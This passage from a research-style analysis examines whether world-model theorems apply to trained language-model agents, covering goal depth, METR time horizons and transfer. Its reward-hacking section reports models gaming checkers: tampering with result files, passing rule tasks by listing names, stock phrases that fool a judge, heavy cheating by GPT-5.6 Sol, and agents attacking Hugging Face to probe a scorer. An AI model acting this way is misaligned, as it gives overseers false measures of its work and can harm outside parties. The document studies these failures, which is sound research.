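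In an environment like *Memphis*, the trainer doesn't know the probabilities either. The simulator's instructions contain no rules about particular plans, shops or outcomes, so nobody has written down how often a worker turns up late. To reward a correct judgement of that chance, a trainer would first have to estimate it by running the simulator repeatedly from the same situation. If the true chance is near one half, estimating it to within five percentage points takes about 400 runs.

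## Whether long tasks are deep in the theorems' sense

The error bound in the 2025 theorem tightens as goals get deeper, where depth is the number of sub-goals the agent must meet in order. Long training tasks therefore support an accurate world model only if they are also deep. Developers and evaluators usually measure length by the tokens a model writes while it reasons, the tool calls it makes, or the time a person would need for the same work, and none of these determines depth.

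### A long repair and a short upgrade

Suppose a model has to write a test that exposes a bug, then get the whole test suite to pass, then submit the change. The goal has a depth of three whether the model takes 20 tool calls or 200, because all the reading, editing and retesting between one sub-goal and the next falls under "eventually".

Now suppose a model has to install twelve database upgrades in order. A failed upgrade corrupts the data, so each one has to work the first time. Each upgrade adds two sub-goals, running the command and seeing it succeed in the next step, so the goal has a depth of 24. The job would take a person perhaps ten minutes.

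The table compares these with two other tasks. The tokens, calls and times are rough guesses for illustration.

| Task | Reasoning tokens | Tool calls | Human time | Goal depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a hard mathematics problem without tools | 30,000 | 0 | 2 hours | 1 |
| Repair the bug | 100,000 | 200 | 1 day | 3 |
| Install the upgrades | 1,000 | 12 | 10 minutes | 24 |
| Bet on 100 runs of the flaky test | 100 | 101 | 5 minutes | 201 |

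The theorem requires competence at a whole family of diagnostic goals of depth n. A model that always installs the upgrades correctly is competent at one goal of depth 24, so that success alone does not justify setting n to 24 either.

The theorem and the best-known measure of task length also treat repetition differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says a task should be a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split. In the theorem's sense, the same thousand problems have a depth of at least 1,000 when posed as an ordered sequence of sub-goals. The proof's diagnostic goals consist almost entirely of such repetition, so by METR's standard they would be short tasks however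 many runs they included.

### Time horizons

A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR expects the model to succeed on half of its attempts. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to these times and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

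When *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at 4 hours.

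These estimates have become more fragile as models solve more of the tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The estimates also depend on how METR scores attempts that cheat.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's newer evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended. Models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful.

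METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that the model works for 16 hours. Agents are faster largely because they take fewer actions. They look up less information, and they often write code in one go where a person would write it in stages.

Agents do less well on work that comes up inside a company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models. Naam calculates from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after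 adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. These figures differ from METR's partly because METR times people who are new to the task, and an expert in the particular field may be much faster.

### Why a horizon gives neither n nor δ

Converting a time horizon into a goal depth would require a fixed number of sub-goals per hour of human work, but the table above shows that this number can vary widely. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold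 increases.

The 50% success rate can't be converted into δ either, because it is an average over different tasks. If a model succeeded half the time on a single task that a competent person can complete, its failure rate on that task would be about 0.5, since the best achievable chance of success is presumably close to one. But METR reports that on tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its failure rate on the tasks it always failed was 1, so no worst-case bound below 1 holds for it even on METR's own tasks.

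Little would follow from these averages even under the versions of the theorem that fit language models better. Cifuentes's theorem for randomized policies requires a failure rate below 0.5 on every goal, and a coin flip already achieves 0.5 on the diagnostic goals. An average failure rate of 0.2 (80% success) would satisfy the condition in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, but the bound would then allow an average error of more than 0.2 in the recovered probabilities at any depth. Even these weak bounds don't follow from a time horizon, because METR's tasks are not diagnostic goals.

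Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success does not address reliability at all. Low reliability alone would not rule out applying the 2025 theorem, because a deterministic agent with a failure rate of 0.9 can still reveal accurate probabilities if its goals are deep enough. The objection is stronger for language models, because they choose partly at random.

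### How failures accumulate

If every step carries the same independent risk of a fatal error, the chance of finishing falls geometrically with the number of steps. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 22 steps about 80% of the time, 69 steps half the time, and 200 steps only 13% of the time. Halving the risk per step roughly doubles the number of steps the model can complete at any given success rate, so a small gain in per-step reliability can produce a large gain in time horizon.

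A constant risk of failure per hour of work doesn't fit the measured results well. If the risk were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate. OpenAI's 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks would then imply about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI estimated 35%. GPT-5's results differ even more from the prediction. METR normally runs each task six times. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would end the same way on about 3% of tasks, but GPT-5's did so on two thirds.

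Both results suggest that many failures come from tasks the model can't do at all, rather than from slips that accumulate over a long task. OpenAI's figures might also reflect which long tasks its researchers choose to hand over. Either way, a longer time horizon may mean a model has learned to do new kinds of work, rather than that it can complete more steps in order.

An experiment on depth would vary only the number of outcomes that must occur in sequence, and keep the tools, the environment and the difficulty of each step fixed. Time-horizon data can't isolate the effect of depth, because an eight-hour task usually differs from a one-hour task in much more than the number of steps. Richens and colleagues varied depth in their 20-state experiment, but their agents planned from explicit world models, so the results don't show how a language model's success changes with depth.

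The 2025 theorem can still guarantee accuracy when most long attempts fail, because execution mistakes and false beliefs affect success differently. Suppose an agent correctly bets that the flaky test will pass more than 60 times in 100 runs, but fails four episodes out of five through unrelated mistakes. It still succeeds about 20% of the time, a failure rate of 0.8. An agent that makes the opposite bet succeeds only about 2% of the time, even if it makes no other mistakes. A failure rate of at most 0.9 therefore rules out the wrong bet while allowing many execution mistakes.

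### Committing before the evidence arrives

In the theorem's diagnostic goals, the agent places its bet with its first action. *What Capable Agents Must Know* calls this a "one-shot binary commitment". Agents that use tools rarely have to commit this way, because they can read the documentation, run the test, and restore a file if a change doesn't work.

Suppose an agent knows how to run tests and count results, but knows nothing about this particular test and treats every pass rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. If it must bet before a hundred runs begin, it switches from betting on "more than k" passes to "at most k" at k = 50. At a true pass rate of 0.7, fewer than one in ten thousand such series have fifty or fewer passes. The agent's failure rate on that goal is therefore above 0.999, which is about as far from meeting the theorem's condition as an agent can get.

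If the same agent first watches 50 runs, its estimate of the pass rate will typically be off by about 0.065. That happens to equal the error that the theorem's general formula allows for a perfect agent betting on 50 runs. So an agent that can easily experiment may reach the accuracy that the theorem guarantees without storing anything about the test beforehand.

Richens and colleagues allow for such agents. They write that where nobody can feasibly learn a model in advance, agents will need to do some learning during the task, limited by the speed of interaction. They also suggest that agents might have to solve the diagnostic goals without repeated attempts if mistakes could kill them. That constraint would favour stored knowledge, but coding agents seldom face it.

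METR's tasks put little pressure of this kind on an agent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. In that list, METR calls the tasks "unpunishing" and says few of them require efficient use of a limited resource. METR does limit the tokens and time in each run, so an agent can't keep trying things out indefinitely.

### A stored model or a way of building one

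Whether an agent that learns during the episode has a world model depends on what counts as part of the agent. With an empty history, the bets of the agent that knows nothing about the test imply a pass rate of about 0.5. If an observer gives the same policy a transcript in which 35 of 50 runs passed, its bets imply a rate of about 0.7, and if the observer forges a transcript with only 10 passes, its bets imply about 0.2. The evidence for the rate is in the transcript, and the trained weights contain a procedure for turning it into a prediction.

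The procedure can contain knowledge from training. An agent that considers all pass rates equally likely should put the chance of a second pass at two thirds after seeing one pass. An agent trained in environments where half the tests passed 95% of the time and the other half passed 5% of the time should put it at about 0.9, because a test that passes once is very probably one of the tests that usually pass. An observer can therefore learn something about the range of environments an agent expects from how quickly its bets change. In this sense the policy may hold a model of a family of environments without holding a model of the one it is in.

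The memory result in *What Capable Agents Must Know* helps here because it covers bets an agent makes after some history. It requires a competent policy to respond differently to a transcript with 45 passes in 50 runs than to one with 5. This rules out an agent that relies on a pass rate memorized in training and ignores the transcript. But the weights need not store any pass rate, since a model can meet the condition by reading its own transcript.

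For a learner of this kind, the theorems can therefore guarantee at most predictions that depend on the history. These predictions amount to a world model in the report's sense only once the history has supplied the evidence. An auditor could not extract a model of a new sandbox before the agent had explored it, and would have to query the agent by giving it realistic transcripts.

Some agents can succeed without building even a temporary model. Suppose one of twenty possible edits repairs a bug. An agent tries them in a fixed order, runs the tests after each, and undoes every edit that fails. It needs 10.5 attempts on average and never more than twenty. Because it always passes the tests eventually, which is the best any agent can do, its failure rate is zero. It only has to remember which edits it has tried.

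When attempts are limited, knowing which edits are most promising becomes useful again. With only five attempts, the agent succeeds 25% of the time, and an agent that can pick out those edits does better. Even then, it may only need to rank the edits, not know how likely each one is to work. It needs the probabilities when it has to compare an edit with another option, such as a slower repair that is more likely to succeed.

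Evidence about real agents is mixed. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault exposes others that an agent can understand only if it remembers its earlier attempts. Success depends heavily on information the agent gets during the episode. But METR also found that agents often write working code in one go, which suggests that they already know much of what their code will do. Giving agents the same tasks with fewer chances to run the tests could help separate stored knowledge from trial and error. An agent with enough stored knowledge should do almost as well as before, while one that depends on trial and error should do much worse.

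### One reward for the whole sequence

Even a task with many ordered sub-goals may train a much shallower goal, because the checker often checks only the end result. In the database example, a model could export the data, install the newest version from scratch and import the data again, and a checker that inspects only the final database would accept this. The solution may be sensible, but it replaces a goal of depth 24 with one of depth one. To reward the original sequence, the checker would need a log of every upgrade and its result.

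Even with such a log, a single reward at the end gives little information about each step. If every upgrade works 90% of the time, all twelve succeed in about 28% of attempts. An attempt that fails at the last upgrade receives the same zero as one that fails at the first, and training makes the eleven successful upgrades less likely along with the failed one. Averaging over many attempts partly corrects this, because good steps appear more often in attempts that pass.

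Giving partial credit for each completed sub-goal, as Lyu and colleagues do in their simulated tasks, provides more information and also changes what the model is rewarded for. An agent that completes eleven of twelve upgrades has failed the goal under the theorem's definition, but it gets 92% of the reward if the checker scores the share completed.

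## Reward hacking and what the trained policy is competent at

The theorems assume a limit on how often an agent fails at its goals, but training reduces how often a model fails its checks. For example, a checker might give 92% of the reward for eleven upgrades out of twelve, even though the model failed the goal of completing all twelve. Reward hacking is a more serious case of this mismatch. A policy that satisfies the checker without achieving the goal can score well and still fail often, so a high training score doesn't show that the theorems' condition holds.

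### From false passes to a failure rate

Suppose a model passes 90% of its checks, but in 30% of those passes the checker accepted work that did not achieve the goal. The model's true success rate is then 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If a perfect policy would almost always succeed, δ is about 0.37, rather than the 0.10 calculated from the pass rate.

The theorems depend on the level of true success, whether it is rising or falling. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines hacking as a rise in measured reward between two points in training while true success falls. A model whose measured success rose from 50% to 90% while its true success rose from 45% to 63% would not count as hacking under this definition, but its failure rate would still be 0.37.

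The damage to the error bound depends on which theorem applies. These are the figures for the flaky test with a 0.7 pass rate.

| Condition on the agent | Bound at δ = 0.10 | Bound at δ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on every goal, deterministic policy, depth 100 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Limit on every goal, randomized policy, 100 runs | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Limit on average only, regret part alone (γ = 0.25) | 0.15 | 0.56 |

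The first two bounds barely change, because the limit applies to each goal separately. Over a long series of runs, a badly wrong bet fails almost every time, so a limit of 0.37 rules it out nearly as well as 0.10 does. The higher limit only permits a few more mistakes near the switching point, where a deterministic agent can bet on a side whose chance of winning is as low as 39%, down from 47%. The bound for randomized policies is more fragile, because it disappears when δ reaches one half. With a measured success rate of 90%, that happens once false passes make up about 44% of all passes.

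The average bound from *What Capable Agents Must Know* adds the regret directly to the error, and greater depth doesn't reduce it. A confidently wrong bet may lose as little as two thirds of the achievable success, so with an average failure rate of 0.37, more than half of all bets could be confident mistakes. An error bound of 0.56 is no help, because guessing one half for every probability, without looking at the agent, is never off by more than 0.5.

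### When false passes cluster

The small change in the first bound depends on false passes being spread evenly across goals. Suppose a sandbox has 100 commands like the flaky test, each with its own diagnostic goals. If 30% of the passes on every goal are false, each goal has a failure rate of 0.37, and the error for every command is at most 0.08.

Suppose instead that all the passes are genuine for 70 of the commands and false for the other 30. The measured success rate is still 90% and the true rate is still 63%. The bound for the 70 commands is 0.07, slightly better than before, but δ is 1 for the other 30, so the theorem places no limit on the errors there. An auditor who saw only the overall rates could not distinguish the two cases or know which 30 estimates to distrust.

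An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that hacking can cluster in this way. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, which is its usual method, the model's 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. The first figure reflects success at the tasks' goals, while the second also counts passing the checks by cheating.

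When METR left out the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval is so wide because every attempt METR had for several informative long tasks involved cheating, which left no data for those tasks. METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. It also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate may not be a fixed property of the model.

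### Hacking rates during training

A checker's error rate is a poor guide to how much a model will exploit the checker. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that whether the model can learn to trigger the errors matters more than how often they occur. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, reversing the reward on a random 40% of questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues, a checker that also rewarded a particular word lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. Random errors favour no particular behaviour, so they mostly slow learning, whereas training could reinforce the use of the rewarded word.

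Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hacking develops during training. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, and a second language model, the checker, marked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With a weak checker, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger checker, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

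Before training, the weak checker had wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria. The later figures cover only new credits, so the false share of all credits would have been lower. Still, an audit before training would have badly underestimated how much of the model's improvement was false. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak checker peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

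In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, changing only the checker. The task was to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west, such as "trains with a red car go east". One checker tested whether the model's answer gave the right direction for each train, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains without finding a rule. The other checker renamed the trains and tested the same answer again, so that a real rule would still pass but a list of names would fail. Under the first checker, a gap between apparent and real success opened midway through training and kept growing. Gupta and Joshi put the gap at 3.5 out of 10 by step 500. Under the second checker, the gap stayed near zero.

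Helff and colleagues also tested finished models, which together took these shortcuts 458 times in the ten harder levels and 40 times in the ten easier ones. Models trained without verifiable rewards took none, but the two groups differ in other ways too, so the training experiment is better evidence of what causes the shortcuts.

Training on a faulty checker does not always increase hacking. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on 250 short Python problems. One version received its reward from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other from a newer set of about a hundred per problem. After 400 steps, the version trained on the better tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on new problems. The original tests inflated the training score by 8.37 points, but the share of false passes stayed about the same from the first few steps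 onward. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and training did not teach it to write more of them or to stop.

In Zhang's experiment, a check before training identified which problems had weak tests. The share of passes that were false was 43.8 percentage points higher on those problems than on the others. About half of all false passes came from programs that were actually wrong. Zhang limits the conclusions to small models, short tasks and 400 steps, and cites work by Zhao and colleagues on long agent tasks, where the verification gap grew by 28 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code size.

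An experiment by Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, may explain the disagreement. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer without changing the checker's error rate. Before training, about 13% of the network's rewarded answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem had a different accepted wrong answer, but the share ended at 16% when all 64 problems had the same one.

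This happens because the network uses the same parameters for every problem, so accepting the wrong answer on one problem raises its probability on all of them, and rejecting it lowers that probability. The effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters. However, with one shared wrong answer, the results of ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, and whether hacking rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate. Only the tendency for shared flaws to produce more hacking held at every learning rate where training converged.

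The idea fits the two larger experiments. Listing the eastbound trains worked on all of Helff and colleagues' tasks, while the largest group of false passes in Zhang's experiment consisted of 55 different wrong programs. If the idea also holds for large models, training will tend to remove isolated errors and amplify flaws that a whole task family shares. Hacking would then affect whole groups of goals, which is the worse case for the theorems.

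All four experiments used tasks with a single answer, for which the theorems guarantee little. Gupta and Joshi found no studies of training against the checkers used for agentic tasks, so the evidence there comes from audits. One audit they review searched for incorrect patches that would pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a code-repair benchmark, and for at least 25% in R2E-Gym, a collection built for training. Because the audit searched for such patches deliberately, these figures don't measure how many tasks a trained model exploits.

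In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, were broken. Low-coverage tests, which let incomplete work pass, were the problem in only 4.1% of all tasks according to OpenAI's investigating agents and 9.4% according to its human reviewers. Other tasks had overly strict tests or left out requirements, so correct work could fail. The best model reported had a pass rate of 80.3%. Even if it had falsely passed all the low-coverage tasks the human reviewers found, its true success rate would be about 71%, or higher if strict tests rejected some of its correct work.

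### A world model of the checker

One reply to the objection is that exploiting a checker requires knowing how it behaves. The theorems concern transition probabilities in whatever environment the agent acts in, and that environment can include the checker. A policy that reliably gets past the checker would then still have a world model, though part of it would describe the checker rather than the intended domain.

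The flaky-test goal with ten runs shows what such a model might contain. If the checker reads the results from a file the agent can change, an agent that always writes "low" and changes the file to match gets a perfect score. An observer who treated its bets as predictions of the real results would estimate that the test never passes, although it passes 70% of the time.

The same choices do give information about the file. At k = 0, an honest agent would write "high" and win more than 99.999% of the time. If an agent with the best possible score changes the file instead, the change must work at least that often. The policy therefore encodes an accurate probability that changing the file will work, but nothing about the test.

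This would change if tampering with the file worked only, say, 80% of the time. To pass as often as possible, an agent should then bet honestly when the more likely side has more than an 80% chance, and tamper otherwise. With ten runs, it bets "high" honestly up to k = 5, tampers at k = 6 and k = 7, and bets "low" honestly from k = 8. From these choices, an observer can infer that the pass rate is between about 0.6 and 0.8 and that tampering works between 65% and 85% of the time. An agent that has to weigh hacking against honest work needs to know about both.

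Knowledge of the checker and of the domain also overlap when the checker runs the model's work. A program must behave correctly on a unit test's inputs to pass it, even if passing is the model's only goal. But three tests per problem cover only three inputs. Knowing how files and commands behave in a code sandbox helps with both honest repairs and tampering. There is almost no overlap in Helff and colleagues' task, since a model can list the eastbound trains without knowing what they have in common. Overly strict tests create the opposite problem, because a model may have to match details missing from the task description.

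The reply also overstates what an exploit requires. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that was trained against a language-model judge and came to answer with the same stock phrase 94% of the time, because the judge accepted it. Training reinforced the phrase, and the model didn't need to predict anything about the judge. This policy is as uninformative as the regulator that does the same thing in every state. As with any one-step goal, the choice of phrase shows at most that the judge accepts it at least as often as the alternatives.

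In a July 2026 case, agents did try to learn about their checker. OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR based this on about 1,300 transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

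The incident supports the claim that hacking can give agents a reason to model a checker. It doesn't show that these agents already had an accurate model, since an agent with one would have had less reason to investigate. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached their results, which METR understands it did not do. Many of the agents had also mistakenly been given impossible tasks. When a goal is impossible, any behaviour meets the theorems' condition. But an agent that can fool the checker can still get a reward, so hacking becomes the only behaviour that training could reinforce.

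### What better checkers would change

A better checker brings the measured failure rate closer to the true one. The renaming test did this by checking for a property that real rules have and lists of names lack. For code, the nearest equivalent is to run the program on inputs the model has not seen. Zhang's larger test set, which had many more inputs, removed the inflation in the training score but added little to what the small model could do. Gupta and Joshi report that tightening the scoring programs for one set of tool-use tasks reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. But they found only seven studies that tested defences against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models.

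Even an accurate checker can measure the wrong thing. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger checker, judges who used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the model from before training. The criteria were mostly about whether an answer contained certain points. Training made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The model improved at the written goal but not at the intended one. It could still meet the theorems' condition, but only for the written goal, which nobody wanted for its own sake.

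The diagnostic goals would be unusually easy to protect from reward hacking in a synthesized environment, where the trainer can set the reward for each bet to that bet's true chance of winning. If the pass rate and the scoring program stay outside the sandbox, the agent cannot change its reward after placing its opening bet.

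## How far trained competence transfers beyond its task families

Even a perfect checker would show only that a model achieves the goals it trained on. Few training collections contain the diagnostic goals, so inferring a world model from training usually requires assuming that competence extends to goals the model has never practised. Researchers use "generalization" for several kinds of extension, and success at one is often weak evidence for another.

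### Four distances of transfer

Suppose a model has trained on repairing bugs in one software sandbox. A later task could differ from its training in four ways.

| Distance | Example | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| New instances of a trained family | Another bug of the same kind in the same project | Whether the training success rate reflects skill or memory |
| New goals in a trained environment | In the same project, choose how many times to rerun a flaky test | The 2025 theorem |
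| New environments of a known kind | A project with unfamiliar build tools | Something like the domain-shift theorem |
| New kinds of task | Rebooking a customer's flight | Claims about general ability |

The 2025 theorem requires transfer to new goals in the same environment, but it does not require transfer between environments, such as from code repair to flight tasks. The domain-shift theorem requires an agent to earn the same reward after a known change to how its environment works. Moving to a project with unfamiliar tools usually changes more than that, including which variables exist, so good results there only resemble what the theorem requires.

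### Harder goals in the same environment

There is little evidence about how trained agents handle new goals, but one experiment comes close to testing this. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in five text environments: an online shop, question answering with a search engine, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They split each environment's tasks into easy and hard groups by how often the 7B model already succeeded, then trained on one group and tested on both.

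Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the 7B model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5, compared with 81.4 after training on hard tasks. Training on easy household tasks raised the 3B model's score on hard ones from 8.0 to 82.0, compared with 92.9 after training on hard tasks. Question answering improved much less. The 7B model's score on hard questions rose from 10.4 to 21.1 after training on easy questions, and only to 27.0 after training on hard ones.

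The shopping result is encouraging for applying the 2025 theorem, because different orders in one shop are different goals in one environment. But the hard orders have the same form as the easy ones, so a model can learn to search, compare descriptions and buy, and apply that routine to any product without judging how likely an outcome is. Xi and colleagues also define the environments' transitions as deterministic, so the model has no probabilities between 0 and 1 to encode. The experiment shows that competence can spread to harder goals of a familiar form, but it does not test whether competence spreads to bets on uncertain outcomes.

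### Unfamiliar tools

Other studies test models on tools they have not seen. In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned checkpoint, using only the synthesized general tasks and with long reasoning switched off. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools had not appeared in the reinforcement learning. One of them, τ²-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Reinforcement learning on only code and search brought no improvement on the three benchmarks.

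The difference is striking because the general tasks are only a small share of DeepSeek's agent tasks. But the result for code and search comes from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and DeepSeek does not report matching the training budgets. The synthesized tasks also look more like the benchmarks, since both involve calling specialized functions, so either this similarity or the variety of the tasks could explain the transfer.

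Training on a few environments can produce some transfer. In *AutoForge*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2025) synthesized ten environments with 1,078 tasks and trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. They then tested it on ACEBench-zh, a Chinese tool-use benchmark with its own formats for conversations and tool calls. The training was all in English and included none of the benchmark's tools. Fine-tuning on successful attempts improved the score, and reinforcement learning improved it further. Cai and colleagues left varying the number of environments to future work, so their experiment can't show whether ten worked better than one.

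Their trained model succeeded 76.3% of the time on the telecom part of τ²-bench when GPT-4.1 played the customer and 90.4% when GPT-5 did, so the score depends partly on things other than the agent. GPT-4.1 sometimes gave wrong information or took wrong actions as the customer, which could make a task impossible. Counting impossible tasks as failures overstates the agent's failure rate as the theorems define it.

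*Agent-World* and *EnvFactory* varied the number of environments. In *Agent-World* (2026), the average score on four tool-use tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978, and most of the gain came by 500. The score on one test, web search, rose from 7% to 47%, which accounts for about half of the average gain. The model with zero environments had no such training, so the 20-point rise combines the effects of training and variety. The rise from 10 environments to 1,978 isolates the effect of variety only if every run had the same total amount of training.

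*EnvFactory* (2026) compares pools of 50, 75 and 85 environments for three Qwen3 models. Larger pools gave better scores on a multi-turn tool-use benchmark, and going from 50 to 75 helped more than going from 75 to 85. The paper interprets this as diminishing returns, but the first step added 25 environments and the second only 10, so the second gain would have been smaller even if every environment had helped equally. The full pool has 2,575 tasks, or about 30 per environment. If the smaller pools kept that ratio, the 50-environment run had about 1,500 tasks, and the extra tasks in the larger pools may explain some of the improvement.

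Some of the benefit of synthetic environments comes from imitation. In *EnvScaler* (2026), supervised fine-tuning alone raised scores on three tool-use benchmarks by about 9, 4 and 12 points, averaged over three models. Reinforcement learning raised scores further, but small models were more easily misled by noisy rewards and learned strategies that carried over poorly to unseen environments.

Lyu and colleagues trained models on tasks that each come with their own tools. They report that their models with 8 to 14 billion parameters beat a 32-billion-parameter model on several benchmarks with unfamiliar tools. They also treat mathematics and search benchmarks as out-of-domain tests, but that label is doubtful because their training mix included 4,000 mathematics and search problems.

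### Different kinds of work

Transfer weakens when the task itself changes. Xi and colleagues took models trained in one of their five environments and tested them in the other four. The table shows how many points the 7B model gained or lost compared with its score before training.

| Trained in | Change in that environment | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
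| Question answering with search | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| Crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| Household | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| Grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3.4 points elsewhere. For the 3B model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points. The effects on other environments varied widely. Training on question answering raised the 7B model's shopping score by 18 points, since both tasks involve writing queries and picking out relevant results, but lowered its household score from 26.6 to 16.8.

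Training in a grid world lowered the 7B model's shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list. In an environment without one, it often failed to produce a valid action. An agent can therefore do well in training by relying on a helpful feature of the interface, and lose much of its competence when the interface changes.

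These experiments compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they measure how training in one environment affects performance in others, not the effect of training on a variety of environments. Training on several environments in turn mostly preserved earlier skills. After moving from the shop to the crafting game, the 7B model still scored 86.3 in the shop, down from 86.5. But the order of training affected performance in unseen environments. A model trained in the grid world and then on question answering scored 15.6 points higher in the crafting game than one trained in the reverse order, a difference that a count of training environments would not capture.

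Transfer is also uneven across problems with a single answer. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation and tables. They trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from a single domain, then tested them on all six. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose even when the training came from another domain. Scores in logic, simulation and tables rose substantially only when the models had trained on that same domain. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each domain appears in pretraining.

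The simulation problems are especially relevant to world models because solving them requires predicting a program's output, or inferring which input produced a given output, without running the program. Training on code, which rewarded models for writing programs that passed tests, did little to improve their ability to predict what a given program would do. Results varied across benchmarks. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7B model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 69.4% on one test of inferring inputs, while a model trained on all six Guru domains scored 61.7%. On a harder simulation test, the mathematics model scored 5.1% and the Guru model 15.6%.

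Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six domains together matched or beat training on the target domain alone. The mixed run used the same 3,000 problems from the target domain plus 15,000 others, so it had six times as much data. They continued each run until its validation accuracy stopped rising, which makes it less likely that the single-domain models just needed more training. The comparison can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

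More demanding training within one domain can hurt performance in another. Cheng and colleagues compared a training run on a mixture of mathematics problems with a run on mostly hard ones. With the harder problems, the score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. Both runs lasted 200 steps, so training length doesn't explain the loss.

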